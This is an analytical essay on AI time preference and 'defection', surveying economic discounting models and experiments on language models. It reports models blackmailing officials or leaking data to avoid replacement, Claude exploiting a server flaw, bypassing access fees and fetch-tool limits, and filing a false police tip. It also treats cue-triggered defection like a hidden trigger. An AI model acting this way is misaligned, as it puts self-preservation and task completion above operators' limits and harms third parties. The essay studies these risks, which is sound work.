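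A constant risk of replacement makes an agent less patient but does not make it change its plans, whereas news about replacement can. Suppose the exponential system in the running example, which loses 3% of value a day, learns on the day it can defect that its operators may replace it before the 100 arrives. Without that news, the 100 is worth 54.4 and the system cooperates. If the chance of replacement is above about 26%, the 100 is worth less than 40 and the system defects, even though its preferences between guaranteed rewards have not changed.

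Experiments by Anthropic come close to this situation. The researchers gave language models from several developers harmless business goals in simulated companies, with access to email and sensitive information. In some tests a model faced replacement by an updated version, and in others the company's direction came to conflict with the model's goal. Models from every developer sometimes blackmailed officials or leaked information to competitors when that was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve the goal. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress in reducing such behaviour in the original blackmail tests.

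These results fit the idea that a change in hazard can trigger defection, but they are weak evidence about waiting because the models did not choose between rewards at different delays. The behaviour also occurred when the goal itself was under threat, so the threat of replacement cannot explain all of it.

### Temptation and cues

A reward can also trigger defection just by being available. In a model Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer proposed in 2001, each option has an ordinary value u and a temptation value v. The agent chooses the option with the highest u + v. Self-control reduces its utility by the highest v among the available options minus the v of the option it chooses.

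Suppose cooperation has a u of 100 and no temptation, and defection has a u of 40. If the temptation to defect is 50, defection scores 40 + 50 = 90, so the agent cooperates, but resisting the temptation lowers its utility from 100 to 50. If the temptation is 70, defection scores 110 and the agent defects. When defection is not an option, the agent cooperates in both cases and loses no utility. Delay can affect u, but the temptation does not depend on how soon the rewards arrive. An agent with a temptation of 70 could therefore cooperate for years and then defect the first time it had the chance.

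Such an agent has one fixed ranking of the sets of options it might face, and it is not time-inconsistent. It would still give up to 60 to avoid ever having the option to defect, because it gets 100 without the option and 40 with it. Economists often treat a wish to limit one's own choices as a sign of present bias, as in the experiment by Augenblick and colleagues, but temptation could also explain it.

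In 2004, Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel published a model of addiction in which cues cause lapses. A person normally plans sensibly and discounts consistently, but a cue in their surroundings may put them into a "hot" state, in which they take the drug regardless of what they would otherwise prefer. Knowing this, they may avoid places where cues are common.

For an AI system, the cue might be a password in a file or a particular phrase in its instructions. If each exposure has a 2% chance of causing a defection, the system has a 36% chance of not defecting in fifty exposures. Its record would show no defections until the first one, even though the risk was the same at every exposure.

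Neither pair of economists was writing about machines, and a neural network may have nothing like a craving. Still, their models, unlike the discounting accounts, imply that making an AI more patient would do little to prevent this kind of defection, whereas keeping passwords out of its files might prevent it entirely.

### Anthropic's incidents of 2026

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes real lapses, which makes it a useful test of these ideas. The company sorted the cases, which it published on 9 October, into four groups:

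- Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
- It worked around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee.
- It used link-shortening services to get around limits on its tool for fetching web pages.

In most cases, Claude ran into a restriction while working on a task and found a way around it instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September. Anthropic had found two recurring problems in those earlier incidents. Claude tended to disregard evidence that it was on the real internet, and it showed "recklessness", meaning it was willing to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task.

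One of the sensitive forms was a police tip line. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. The model's job was to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that the model wrote "I may have information regarding this case" and left the name and contact fields empty.

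Accessing data without paying the fee is the closest of these cases to defection, since Claude gained something at someone else's expense. The false tip brought no obvious gain except completing an exercise. Neither looks like a treacherous turn, because Claude was pursuing its current task, and Anthropic's word "recklessness" is a better description of that than "a hidden long-term plan". Both cases are consistent with the idea that an available opportunity can be enough for defection, but ordinary carelessness explains them equally well.

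Researchers cannot estimate a discount function from records like these. They would need choices between rewards at known delays, with the delay varied and everything else kept the same. When a restriction blocks a task, the choice is usually between working around it and leaving the task unfinished, and leaving it unfinished brings no larger, later reward. A model that cared only about finishing would work around the restriction whether it was perfectly patient or very impatient.

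A list of incidents also omits the occasions when a model met a similar restriction and stopped. Without those, nobody can calculate how often the model violates such restrictions, or whether it does so more often when the reward is near. Even with a complete log, researchers could not distinguish impatience from the model's beliefs about what it would gain or lose by waiting. To detect a preference reversal, they would also have to know how the model ranked the same two options earlier. If a restriction comes up unexpectedly mid-session, the model has no earlier ranking to reverse.

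## Whether language models have a stable time preference

Researchers cannot estimate a discount function from incident reports, but they can cheaply ask a language model thousands of questions about earlier and later payments, at any delay. Several groups have done this, and their results have two competing interpretations.

On one reading, models have acquired a discount function in training whose rate falls with delay, as it does in people. If a model applied the same function to other gains, the example of the 40 and the 100 would be a realistic worry. On the other reading, models have no such function, and a hyperbola happens to fit choices that result from imprecise valuation, the wording of the question and imitation of human answers.

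A model with a stable time preference should show roughly the same discount curve when researchers reword the question or switch to a different test, whereas a curve that is a by-product of the test should change when the test does.

### How imprecise valuation produces a hyperbolic curve

In *Myopia and Discounting* (2017), the economists Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson described an agent that is perfectly patient but can form only noisy estimates of what future rewards will be worth. The noise grows with the delay. A sensible agent will shift each estimate towards what rewards are usually worth, and shift it further when the estimate is less reliable.

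Suppose rewards are worth nothing on average and vary around that average with variance V. The noise in the estimate of a reward t days away has variance N × t. The agent's best guess is then its estimate multiplied by

V/(V + Nt) = 1/(1 + (N/V)t).

This is the hyperbolic discount function, with N/V in place of k. If N/V is 0.1 per day, the agent on average values the 40 and the 100 exactly as the hyperbolic system does. It plans to cooperate and then defects, even though it cares as much about later dates as about the present.

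This agent would wait instead of defecting if it knew precisely what the 100 was worth, whereas the hyperbolic system knows this and takes the 40 anyway. Gabaix and Laibson point out that their agent has no wish to bind itself in advance, because its problem is poor information, not poor self-control. The reversal also depends on how much the agent expects a typical reward to be worth. If it expected 50 instead of 0, it would guess on the day that the 100 was worth 66.7, and would wait. With these figures, it defects only if it expects a typical reward to be worth less than 10.

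Benjamin Enke, Thomas Graeber and Ryan Oprea tested a related idea on people in *Complexity and Time* (2023). Participants valued delayed payments and "atemporal mirrors", which were immediate payments reduced by a stated percentage a stated number of times. Valuations of both showed the same hyperbolic pattern, even though the mirrors required only arithmetic and no waiting. Participants' errors on the mirrors strongly predicted their choices about real delays.

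For example, suppose someone's true discount rate is 10% a month, but each answer they give is 70% the correct weight and 30% a noncommittal weight of one half. A payment one month away then gets a weight of 0.78, one a year away 0.35, and one two years away 0.21. From these answers, a researcher would infer monthly discount rates of 22%, 8.4% and 6.4%, although the true rate never changed.

A language model that has to reply with a single letter has no room to calculate, so it might make similar compromises. Researchers could check by giving models the mirrors as well, such as a choice between $15 and whatever remains of $100 after fifty cuts of 3%, which is about $22. If models made the same errors there as with delayed payments, their discount curves would mostly reflect their arithmetic and very little of their patience.

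### Curves that become more hyperbolic as models improve

The best evidence for a real preference comes from an experiment in *Utility Engineering* (2025). Mazeika, Yin and colleagues asked models to choose between $1,000 now and 0.5 to 30 times as much after a delay of one to sixty months. For each delay, they fitted a curve to the model's choices to find the later amount it valued the same as $1,000 now. If that amount was $2,000 for a one-year delay, for instance, the model's weight for that delay was one half. They then compared each model's weights with the best-fitting exponential and hyperbolic functions.

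The discount weights of OpenAI's GPT-4o fit a hyperbolic curve closely and an exponential curve poorly. More capable models, as measured by MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, tended to fit the hyperbolic curve better and the exponential curve worse.

Noise alone does not explain this trend well, because more capable models tend to answer more consistently. In the same study, the largest models almost never ranked three outcomes in a circle, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. If noise were bending the curves, the bend should fade as models improve, and if better models only gave cleaner answers, both functions should fit them better. Mazeika and colleagues found neither pattern. Imitation could still explain the trend, since a more capable model should also be better at reproducing the human curve it has read about.

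The study contains other signs of settled preferences. GPT-4o and its smaller version ranked outcomes in much the same order when the researchers changed the language, punctuation, phrasing or option labels, or placed the question after long software logs. When asked open-ended questions, the largest models named their top-ranked option more than 60% of the time. These checks concerned general outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot, so they do not show that the discount curves are equally robust. When a model had no strong preference, its answer could depend on the labels, with GPT-4o leaning towards the option marked A and Claude 3.5 Sonnet towards the one marked B.

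Mazeika and colleagues also asked models about futures in which their own ranking of two outcomes had reversed. More capable models disliked the larger reversals more. A system with this dislike would have a motive to prevent its own preference reversals if it foresaw them. However, the question covered changes of values from any cause, and the models didn't have to give anything up to state a dislike.

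Two features of the discounting experiment limit what it can establish. The researchers excluded from their main analysis any model whose answers formed no consistent curve, so the trend applies only to the rest. The range of multiples also suited slow discounters better than fast ones. An exponential system that discounted by more than about 5.5% a month would give up $1,000 now only for more than $30,000 in five years. No option was that large, so the researchers would have to extrapolate such a system's curve at long delays.

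The hyperbolic shape alone can't establish that models place considerable weight on the future, though the researchers read it as a sign that they do. A hyperbola with k = 0.1 per month gives a reward five years away a weight of 0.14, whereas an exponential curve that falls by 1% a month gives it 0.55.

### Choices that fit no discount function

Under any ordinary discount function, a longer wait calls for a larger reward. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested whether language models meet this minimal requirement. One set of questions offered a choice between a smaller sum today and $25, $55 or $85 after a wait of between a week and six months. Another combined seven pairs of amounts, from $6 against $7 to $40 against $57, with six pairs of dates. The researchers then estimated how the chance of choosing the later payment depended on the length of the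 wait and the size of the premium for waiting.

The premium needed for Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, to choose a later reward fell as the delay grew. Most of the other models also lacked a sensible pattern, including several that reason in writing before they answer. The clearest exception was the larger Qwen3-8B, for which the premium rose with the delay, but its indifference points moved when the researchers switched its reasoning off.

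These models could choose consistently in other tasks. With reasoning switched on, their choices satisfied the standard axioms of rational choice more often, and Qwen3-4B chose between gambles and sure sums almost exactly by expected value. A model can value a gamble by multiplying the prize by its probability, but to calculate whether $40 today is better than $57 in six weeks, it must first assume an interest rate or a need for cash. Reasoning can therefore make a model's choices about gambles precise while leaving its choices about delay as arbitrary as before.

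The second set of questions could have helped show whether a model's discount rate falls, but the published analysis cannot detect this. The questions included three pairs of dates two weeks apart: today and two weeks, two weeks and four, and four weeks and six. A hyperbolic discounter would be most willing to wait in the last case. The equation used in the analysis contains only the premium and the gap between the dates, so it does not distinguish the three cases. The analysis can still show whether a model responds sensibly to delay.

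The largest model that Tak and colleagues tested had 70 billion parameters, and most had under 10 billion. Their results are therefore compatible with those of Mazeika and colleagues, who excluded models this erratic. The two studies suggest that many weaker models have no discount curve, and that one appears as models become more capable. They don't establish whether the curve is a property of the model or a result of how researchers ask the question.

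### One line of instruction

If a model has a settled time preference, a single sentence in the prompt should not overturn it. Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, tested this on twelve models from six companies. Each model was given a list of eight choices between small sums, such as 19 cents now or 20 cents in four weeks, and returned only the number of the first choice in which it would take the later payment. The researchers converted that number into a discount factor between 0.62 and 0.95. They repeated the list under a dozen short instructions that told the model, for example, to be a woman, live in Iran or act as a finance minister.

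Mazyaki and colleagues' main measure was a model's discount factor when told to be future-oriented minus its discount factor when told to be present-oriented. The largest possible difference was 0.33. Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini, both of which reason before answering, came near it. GPT-4o instead became less patient when told to think of the future. Grok-3 and Google's Gemma gave the same answer on every trial. The answers of GPT-4o and the small Llama model were so scattered that Mazyaki and colleagues compared such models to random number generators.

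None of these patterns is good evidence of a settled discount function. The two responsive models moved across almost the whole scale because of one sentence. They also became less patient when the prompt described a national disaster and more patient when it cast them as finance ministers. A person in each position might plausibly choose that way, which suggests the models are good at playing a part. An answer that never varies could reflect a firm preference, but could equally be a stock reply to any request for a number between one and eight.

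The format also hides mistakes, because a model that returns one switching point cannot contradict itself within the list and would appear to have a consistent ranking even if it had none.

When told to act as an AI, DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini made patient choices. Mazyaki and colleagues infer that these models have internalised a future orientation for themselves as AI decision makers. They may have, but they could also have been playing "an AI agent" as a character known for calm calculation, just as they played the finance minister.

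Estimates of models' patience have varied as much as estimates of the shape of their discount curves. In 2023, the marketing researchers Ali Goli and Amandeep Singh found that GPT-3.5 took the earlier payment whatever the amounts, and that GPT-4 discounted much more steeply than human respondents. Both models were more patient when the questions were in German or Mandarin. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reported a k of 0.0016 for Claude and Gemini on a standard questionnaire, against 0.013 for people. With the models' k, assuming it is per day, the AI in the running example would value the 100 at about 97 on the day it could defect, and would wait.

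Models changed a great deal between 2023 and 2026, which may account for much of the difference. The questionnaires also differed, and the second one estimates k by assuming that the respondent discounts hyperbolically. It can therefore give a rough measure of patience but provides no evidence that the discount curve is a hyperbola.

### Near pairs and distant pairs

A more direct sign of a falling discount rate is that a model chooses a smaller immediate payment over a larger later one, but switches to the larger one when both are delayed by the same amount. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) includes a test for this reversal among sixteen questions that psychologists and economists designed for people. The test follows a textbook example in which someone takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in thirty-one days to $100 in thirty.

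The researchers asked twelve models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta each question a hundred times. Among the four strongest, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the human-like pair of answers every time, Llama 3 70B did so 93 times, and GPT-4 gave consistent answers every time.

Results this uniform can hardly be random noise, but they are also more regular than human behaviour. In one study that Read and colleagues describe, 37% of people took the smaller payment even when it was 26 weeks away, so at most 63% could have shown the textbook reversal. A model that shows it 100 times out of 100 may have learned the textbook example along with its usual answer.

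The design made recognition easy because the near pair and the distant pair appeared in the same prompt, though with an instruction to treat them as separate. The required format put the choice before the explanation, so a model could not reason in writing before choosing.

Another result in the same paper strengthens the case for imitation. On three questions about risk, Bini and colleagues gave models a summary of the mistakes people typically make and told them to avoid these. The share of rational answers fell by about 29 percentage points, and the share of human-like answers rose by about 20. Describing a human bias seems to have prompted the models to display it. The researchers did not test this on the question about delay, so the result is only suggestive for time preference.

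Bini and colleagues also found that newer models gave human-like answers to questions about preferences more often, and larger models gave rational answers less often. This resembles the trend in the hyperbolic fits. They conjecture that it is partly caused by training on human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce those they like. However, only one of the six preference questions was about time, and GPT-4 went against the trend on that question.

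Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, made the test harder for models to recognize. Their benchmark covers thirty human biases, including hyperbolic discounting, with 1,000 test cases for each. The cases are set in management decisions, such as whether a drug company should go ahead with a clinical trial. Each case has two versions. For hyperbolic discounting, one version offers a pair of options in the near future and the other offers a pair in the distant future. The model answered each version in a separate call, so it could not see the other, and it reasoned freely before choosing. The researchers reversed the order of the options in a random half of the tests.

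The score is usually the difference between the two answers divided by the larger one. For example, answers of 4 and 3 on the seven-point scale used in some of the benchmark's tests would give a score of 0.25. For hyperbolic discounting, the average over twenty models was 0.24, and a program that chose at random scored zero. An average like this could come from a small shift in most cases or a complete swing in about a quarter of them.

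Scores ranged from 0.00 for the smallest Llama model to 0.80 for Microsoft's Phi-3.5, and they did not rise steadily with size. Llama 3.1 scored 0.11 with 8 billion parameters and 0.41 with 70 billion, but Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.15, lower than the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash at 0.29. GPT-4o mini scored 0.03. The benchmark therefore gives little support to the idea that hyperbolic discounting grows with capability.

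Several models appear in more than one of these studies, which allows a rough check on stability. The table compares results for two of them.

| Model | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | $1,000 now or a multiple of it later (Mazeika and colleagues) | Close to a hyperbola |
| GPT-4o | A few cents sooner or later, with instructions about time (Mazyaki and colleagues) | Scattered answers, and less patience when told to be future-oriented |
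| GPT-4o | Near and distant pairs in management decisions (Malberg and colleagues) | Average score of 0.22 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $100 or $110 a day later (Bini and colleagues) | Human-like answers in 100 of 100 runs |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Near and distant pairs in management decisions (Malberg and colleagues) | Average score of 0.15 |

The researchers may have used different versions of GPT-4o, and the measures are not directly comparable. Even so, a single discount function seems unlikely to produce both a smooth hyperbola and answers that resemble random numbers. Gemini's perfect record on the textbook question also shrank to a weak tendency when the setting was unfamiliar and the model could reason first. The second reading fits models of that generation better. Their answers can be very regular within one format, but that regularity does not carry over to other formats.

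Most of the models in these studies date from 2022 to 2025, and developers have since released far more capable ones. If the trend Mazeika and colleagues found has continued, current models should have smoother hyperbolic curves. But if the trend came from imitation, better reasoning could lead them to recognize the familiar question and answer it consistently, as GPT-4 did.

### Why separate answers are not a change of mind

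Even the benchmark's near and distant pairs do not show a model abandoning a plan, because no time passes between the two calls and neither contains a record of the other. In Halevy's terms, the pairs test whether preferences are stationary, and failing that test implies inconsistency only if the model applies the same rule on every date.

The assumption of a stable time preference is in one way safer for a language model than for a person. A model with fixed parameters will respond to a given prompt the same way in March as in January, apart from random variation, while people's preferences change with hunger, income and mood.

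But a model at work would receive different prompts on the two dates. By the time the smaller reward was available, its context might include the date, its earlier decision, a promise to a supervisor and thirty days of unfinished work. Any of these could lead it to keep to the plan, and some could give it a good reason to abandon the plan. A survey that asks about "today" in one call and "in thirty days" in another omits this context.

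The management scenarios may also contain good reasons for both answers, like the birthday in Read and colleagues' example. A company that needs cash this month but expects to have plenty next year could sensibly take a smaller sum now and still plan to wait for a larger one later.

### Whether hypothetical dollars mean anything to a model

None of the models in these experiments received real money. Psychologists who compared real and hypothetical money in the early 2000s found that people discounted both similarly. But people who answer questions about imaginary money know what real money would do for them. A language model has no expenses, and a model that answers one question and stops does not wait through a sixty-month delay.

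To answer, GPT-4o must draw on some idea of who is choosing and why. A financial adviser who assumed 5% annual interest would discount exponentially and be indifferent between $1,000 now and about $1,280 in five years. A typical person in a psychology experiment would want more than $1,280 to wait. Someone who doubted that a stranger would still pay in five years would also discount steeply. If they were unsure how large that risk was, their discount curve could be hyperbolic, by the same argument as for an AI that does not know its chance of being shut down. GPT-4o's hyperbolic curve could therefore reflect its own impatience, an imitation of human impatience, or caution about an unreliable payer, and we cannot tell which from its choices alone.

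Researchers can make clear whose money is at stake by writing the prompt as a request for advice. In *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2026), a user has been offered one sum now or another after a delay and asks which to choose. The experiment combined eight ratios between the sums, twelve delays, and eight factors that scaled both sums, for a total of 768 prompts. Scaling both sums keeps their ratio fixed, so researchers can see whether a model responds to the ratio or to familiar numbers such as $100. Some change with scale would be human-like, since people discount large sums less steeply than small ones.

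A model's advice is easier to interpret than its choices about its own imaginary money, and it matters more directly for an assistant because users may act on it. But advice is weak evidence about defection, because a model could recommend patience to everyone who asked and still take a shortcut in its own work.

A better test would use rewards that training has already taught models to pursue. In the experiments by Højmark and colleagues, models broke a promise to complete a task when they believed the grader would reward them for doing so. A choice between a small score now and a larger score later would involve the same kind of reward. Researchers could vary the delay in steps of work instead of imaginary months, so that a model that chose the larger score would actually have to wait for it.

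## Whether models that choose to wait keep waiting

A model can answer that it would wait a year for money without having to wait. To test whether it sticks to that choice, researchers have to make it choose repeatedly while the smaller reward remains available. Two related experiments from September 2026 did this with a version of the Stanford marshmallow test, in which psychologists left young children alone with a treat and promised a second one to those who waited.

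### Twenty chances to give in

In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026) ran the test on eight language models. At each of 20 steps, a prompt stated how many imaginary minutes had passed, and the model replied either "I wait" or "I eat the marshmallow". Eating earned 1 point and ended the run, while waiting through all 20 steps earned 2 points.

The researchers varied the model's role (child, adult, elderly person or unspecified) and its attitude to sweets (craving, liking, neutral or unstated). In some runs the model played alone, and in others it saw what its companions had done. The model also had a tool for asking itself questions before answering, and the instructions made using it either optional or compulsory. This gives 64 combinations for each model, or 512 in all.

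The models ate the marshmallow in 14,025 of 84,540 runs, or 16.6%. The paper reports 17.6%, which matches an average that counts each of the 512 combinations equally, so the discrepancy may arise because some combinations had more runs than others.

Bogdanov and colleagues drew survival curves, which plot the share of runs still waiting after each step. On the paper's averages, the curve falls from 100% to about 94% at the first step, then declines slowly to about 82% by the end. A model's chance of giving in was therefore 6.2% at the first decision and averaged about 0.7% at each later one.

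The paper also reports a median time to eating of about 17 steps among runs that gave in, but this conflicts with its other figures. Runs lasted 16.5 steps on average, and those that waited to the end contribute at least 15.7 steps to that average. The remaining runs must therefore have lasted fewer than five steps on average.

In *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs*, the same three researchers (Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung, 2026) studied a single model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, in more detail. It gave in during 24.1% of 19,200 runs, and just over half of those failures came at the first step (12.5% of all runs). The two experiments probably share their Gemini data, since both had exactly 15 invalid runs and Gemini gave in about 4,600 times in each. The second therefore does not independently confirm the first.

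The models differed widely. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku rarely gave in at any point. Gemini gave in mostly during the first two or three minutes. Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small, two small open models, gave in most often near the start and again after minute 14.

### Why discounting cannot explain the late failures

An agent with a fixed discount function should eat the marshmallow immediately or never, because if waiting is worthwhile at the first step, it becomes more worthwhile at every later one. Suppose the agent discounts hyperbolically with k per step. At the start, the 2 points are 20 steps away and worth 2/(1 + 20k), which is more than 1 if k is below 0.05. With k at 0.04, they are worth 1.11 at the start and 1.43 at the halfway point.

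The same is true of exponential and beta-delta discounting. An exponential agent waits if it discounts by less than about 3.4% a step. It has no reason to wait for a while and then eat, because the marshmallow never grows.

In the marshmallow test, the smaller reward is available from the start, and only the larger one gets closer as time passes. The test therefore cannot produce the reversal in the running example, which happens because the smaller reward gets closer.

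Discounting could still explain the early spike if models in some runs were impatient enough to eat at once. The spike also fits the idea that a model samples a character and then stays in it, since an impatient character would eat at the first step and a patient one would keep waiting. A small constant chance of error is the simplest explanation for the later failures, though it would not produce the second rise in Llama and Devstral.

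### Reasons that change with time

Each model wrote down its reasoning before answering. Bogdanov and colleagues had another model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, sort the last thought before each failure into one of seven categories. Two of the researchers checked 200 of the labels and mostly agreed with them (a Cohen's kappa of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement). They excluded 245 thoughts that didn't clearly fit any category.

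Impulse or craving accounted for 37% of the remaining reasons, and weighing costs and benefits for 34%. In the first six steps, impulse was the reason in 43% of failures. In the last six steps, impulse fell to 16%, while cost-benefit reasoning rose to 42% and fatigue to 20%.

This superficially resembles a person's willpower wearing down, but a cost-benefit argument for eating is weakest near the end, when waiting a few more imaginary minutes would double the reward. The late reasons were also more often contradictory, with 2.8% supporting both waiting and eating, compared with 0.8% of the early reasons.

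Bogdanov and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that models have learned how people write about self-control, and they do not infer that anything in the model was depleted. They add that the task limits which excuses are plausible, since a model cannot credibly cite a long wait in the first minute. A change in stated reasons is therefore poor evidence of a change in preferences.

### How much of the impatience was role-play

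The assigned roles had by far the largest effects. Bogdanov and colleagues measured them as odds ratios. The odds are the chance of giving in at a step divided by the chance of not giving in. Playing a child multiplied the odds by 8.65 compared with playing an adult, and playing an elderly person multiplied them by 5.60. If a model playing an adult gave in 0.5% of the time at some step, one playing a child in the same conditions would give in 4.2% of the time.

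For Gemini alone, Manakina and colleagues found an odds ratio of 66.3 for the child role, which would raise the chance of giving in from 0.5% to 25%. Gemini's odds of giving in were also 97% lower when its character was neutral about sweets than when the character craved them.

When the researchers removed both the age and the attitude to sweets, the models waited to the end in nearly every run of both experiments. The models' reasons also fit the roles they played. When playing children, they mostly cited impulse (54%), whereas when playing elderly people, they mostly weighed costs and benefits (64%).

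A model playing a child who craves sweets is arguably playing the part badly if it waits patiently for 20 minutes, so most of the failures may reflect obedience to the role rather than the model's own impatience. They could still cause harm, because operators give models roles in ordinary use, and a document or conversation can suggest one by accident. If the context suggests an impulsive character, a model that normally waits may stop waiting.

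Near-perfect waiting by a model given no role also does not establish that the model is patient. The marshmallow test and its moral are famous, so the model may have learned in training that waiting is the approved answer. Waiting also requires only another short reply, and the points have no value to the model outside the game.

Requiring the models to question themselves raised the odds of giving in at each step by 10% across the eight models and by 42% for Gemini. Gemini ate in 25.8% of runs when it had to use the tool and 22.3% when the tool was optional. Manakina and colleagues suggest that the questions draw attention to the temptation. The difference persisted when they removed the roles, so role-play is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

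Seeing other agents had a less consistent effect. It made no detectable difference across the eight models, though Gemini's odds of giving in were 22% lower when it played alone.

All eight models date from 2024 or 2025, and most were small or cheap versions even then, so the results are weak evidence of how often current leading models would give in.

### Patience inferred from job search

*What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a study from the US Federal Reserve, adapted a model of unemployment that the economist John McCall published in 1970. Each day, an unemployed worker gets a job offer at a random wage. The worker can accept and earn that wage permanently, or refuse, collect a benefit for the day and see another offer tomorrow. Patient workers hold out for higher wages.

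The lowest wage a worker will accept, called the reservation wage, reveals the worker's discount factor. If w is the reservation wage, b is the benefit and G is the average amount by which a new offer exceeds w, counting lower offers as zero, then

w − b = G × δ/(1 − δ).

The left side is what the worker gives up today by refusing an offer of w, and the right side is the discounted value of perhaps getting a better offer.

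Cook and colleagues presented a range of offers to eight open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They varied the benefit, the average and spread of the offers, and the chance that everything would end on any given day. They also framed the same problem as selling a good or a financial asset.

The inferred discount factors mostly averaged between 0.2 and 0.8 per period. Taken literally, even 0.8 implies extreme impatience. A reward of 100 due in twenty days would be worth about 1 today, so a model that discounted like this would take a small immediate reward over a much larger later one. Cook and colleagues had expected some impatience, because developers train models to satisfy users quickly and with few follow-up questions.

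However, a rule of thumb could produce the same numbers without any time preference. Suppose a model accepts any offer above the average. If the benefit is 100 and offers average 120 with a standard deviation of 20, its reservation wage is 120, G is about 8, and the formula gives a δ of 0.71. If offers average 108 instead, δ falls to 0.50, and the model would seem less patient even though it was following the same rule.

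The results fit a rule of this kind fairly well. Reservation wages rose with the average offer in every model. The spread of offers had little effect in most models, though it matters a great deal to a patient searcher.

The chance that everything would end also had little effect, although a worker who took it into account would accept lower wages as it rose. Reservation wages were mostly around 200, and a typical change in that chance moved them by less than 2 in seven of the eight models. In the eighth, OLMo 2, a typical increase in the chance raised the reservation wage by about 6 instead of lowering it.

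The estimates were also unstable. For a single model and description, the standard deviation of δ was usually 0.2 to 0.3. Describing the problem as job search instead of an asset sale raised the estimate by 0.46 for Mistral Small 3.1 and lowered it by 0.38 for Phi 4. Nearly every model accepted some wages below the benefit, which no discount factor can justify. Larger models made fewer such mistakes, but the versions of Phi 4 trained to reason made more than the standard version.

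The study contradicts the marshmallow experiments in one respect, since giving models a persona had almost no effect on their choices. Its personas described characteristics such as age, education and occupation, whereas "a child who craves sweets" is a much more direct instruction about how to behave in front of a marshmallow.

### Cooperation when the end is near

Repeated games are another way to test whether models respond to a hazard. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, had language models play repeated matches against one another and against simple programs. The prompt stated the probability that a match would end after each round.

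Suppose a player faces a program that cooperates until the player defects, and then always defects. If the match ends with probability p after each round, a player who always cooperates earns 3/p on average. A player who always defects earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, which averages 5 + (1 − p)/p in total. Cooperating earns more if p is below 50%. When p is 10%, cooperating earns 30 and defecting earns 14, but when p is 75%, cooperating earns 4 and defecting earns 5.3.

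The table gives the share of moves on which each model cooperated.

| Chance of ending after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 2% | 96% |

Gemini's choices roughly matched the calculated best strategy. Even a perfectly patient player would make the same switch, so Gemini's sharp drop in cooperation is not evidence of steep discounting. The drop does show that a model can go from cooperating in most matches to defecting in nearly all of them when the expected future shortens, even if its preferences stay the same.

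The 75% figures warrant some caution. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament once, in five phases, and replaced unsuccessful players with copies of successful ones between phases. By the fourth phase, 17 of the 24 players were copies of Gemini, so Gemini's own defection had made its environment more hostile. GPT-4o-mini was eliminated after two phases, so there are only about 120 of its moves to analyze.

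Gemini used the stated hazard, but GPT-4o-mini and the models in the job-search study did not. So a researcher can't assume that a model has taken a hazard into account just because it is in the prompt.

### Separating impatience from short planning and error

A choice that looks impatient can have other causes, and Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, developed a method for estimating several of them at once. In their decision model, published in October, the probability of an action is

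(1 − ε) × [(1 − ω) × F + ω × S] + ε/n.

F is the probability of the action when the language model plans through to the last round, discounting each further round by δ. S is the probability when the model considers only the next round, which it does on a share ω of its decisions. The model lapses on a share ε of decisions, picking at random among the n available actions. F and S also depend on how reliably the model chooses the highest-valued action and on any tendency to repeat its previous action.

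The formula shows how easily these causes can be confused in the marshmallow test. A perfectly patient model that looked only one step ahead on 2% of its decisions would eat the marshmallow in about a third of runs. So would a patient model that lapsed into picking at random on 4% of its decisions, since half of those picks would be to eat. The two curves would look almost identical, and neither model has any impatience to correct.

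A habit of repetition could produce the early spike in eating. Gemini ate at the first step in 12.5% of runs, which is odds of 1 to 7. Suppose that waiting once multiplies the odds of waiting again by 20. The odds of eating at each later step would then be 1 to 140, or about 0.7%. Gemini's actual average was slightly under 0.8%. A model with this habit would look impulsive at first and disciplined afterwards, even though how it valued the two rewards never changed.

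Abels and colleagues tested their method on three mid-sized models from 2026 (Gemma 4, Muse Glimmer and Qwen 3.8) in games of up to five rounds about shared resources. The method predicted held-out choices better than a version that assumed near-perfect planning. That version left out all the sources of error at once, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of discounting.

The study gives another reason to doubt what models say about their preferences. In one-off questions about dividing money, the models without an assigned role valued another player's gains about as much as their own, but in the games they gave those gains almost no weight. The gap remained in the final round, when neither discounting nor a short planning horizon could affect the choice. A model's answers about one-off payments may be an equally poor guide to whether it will wait.

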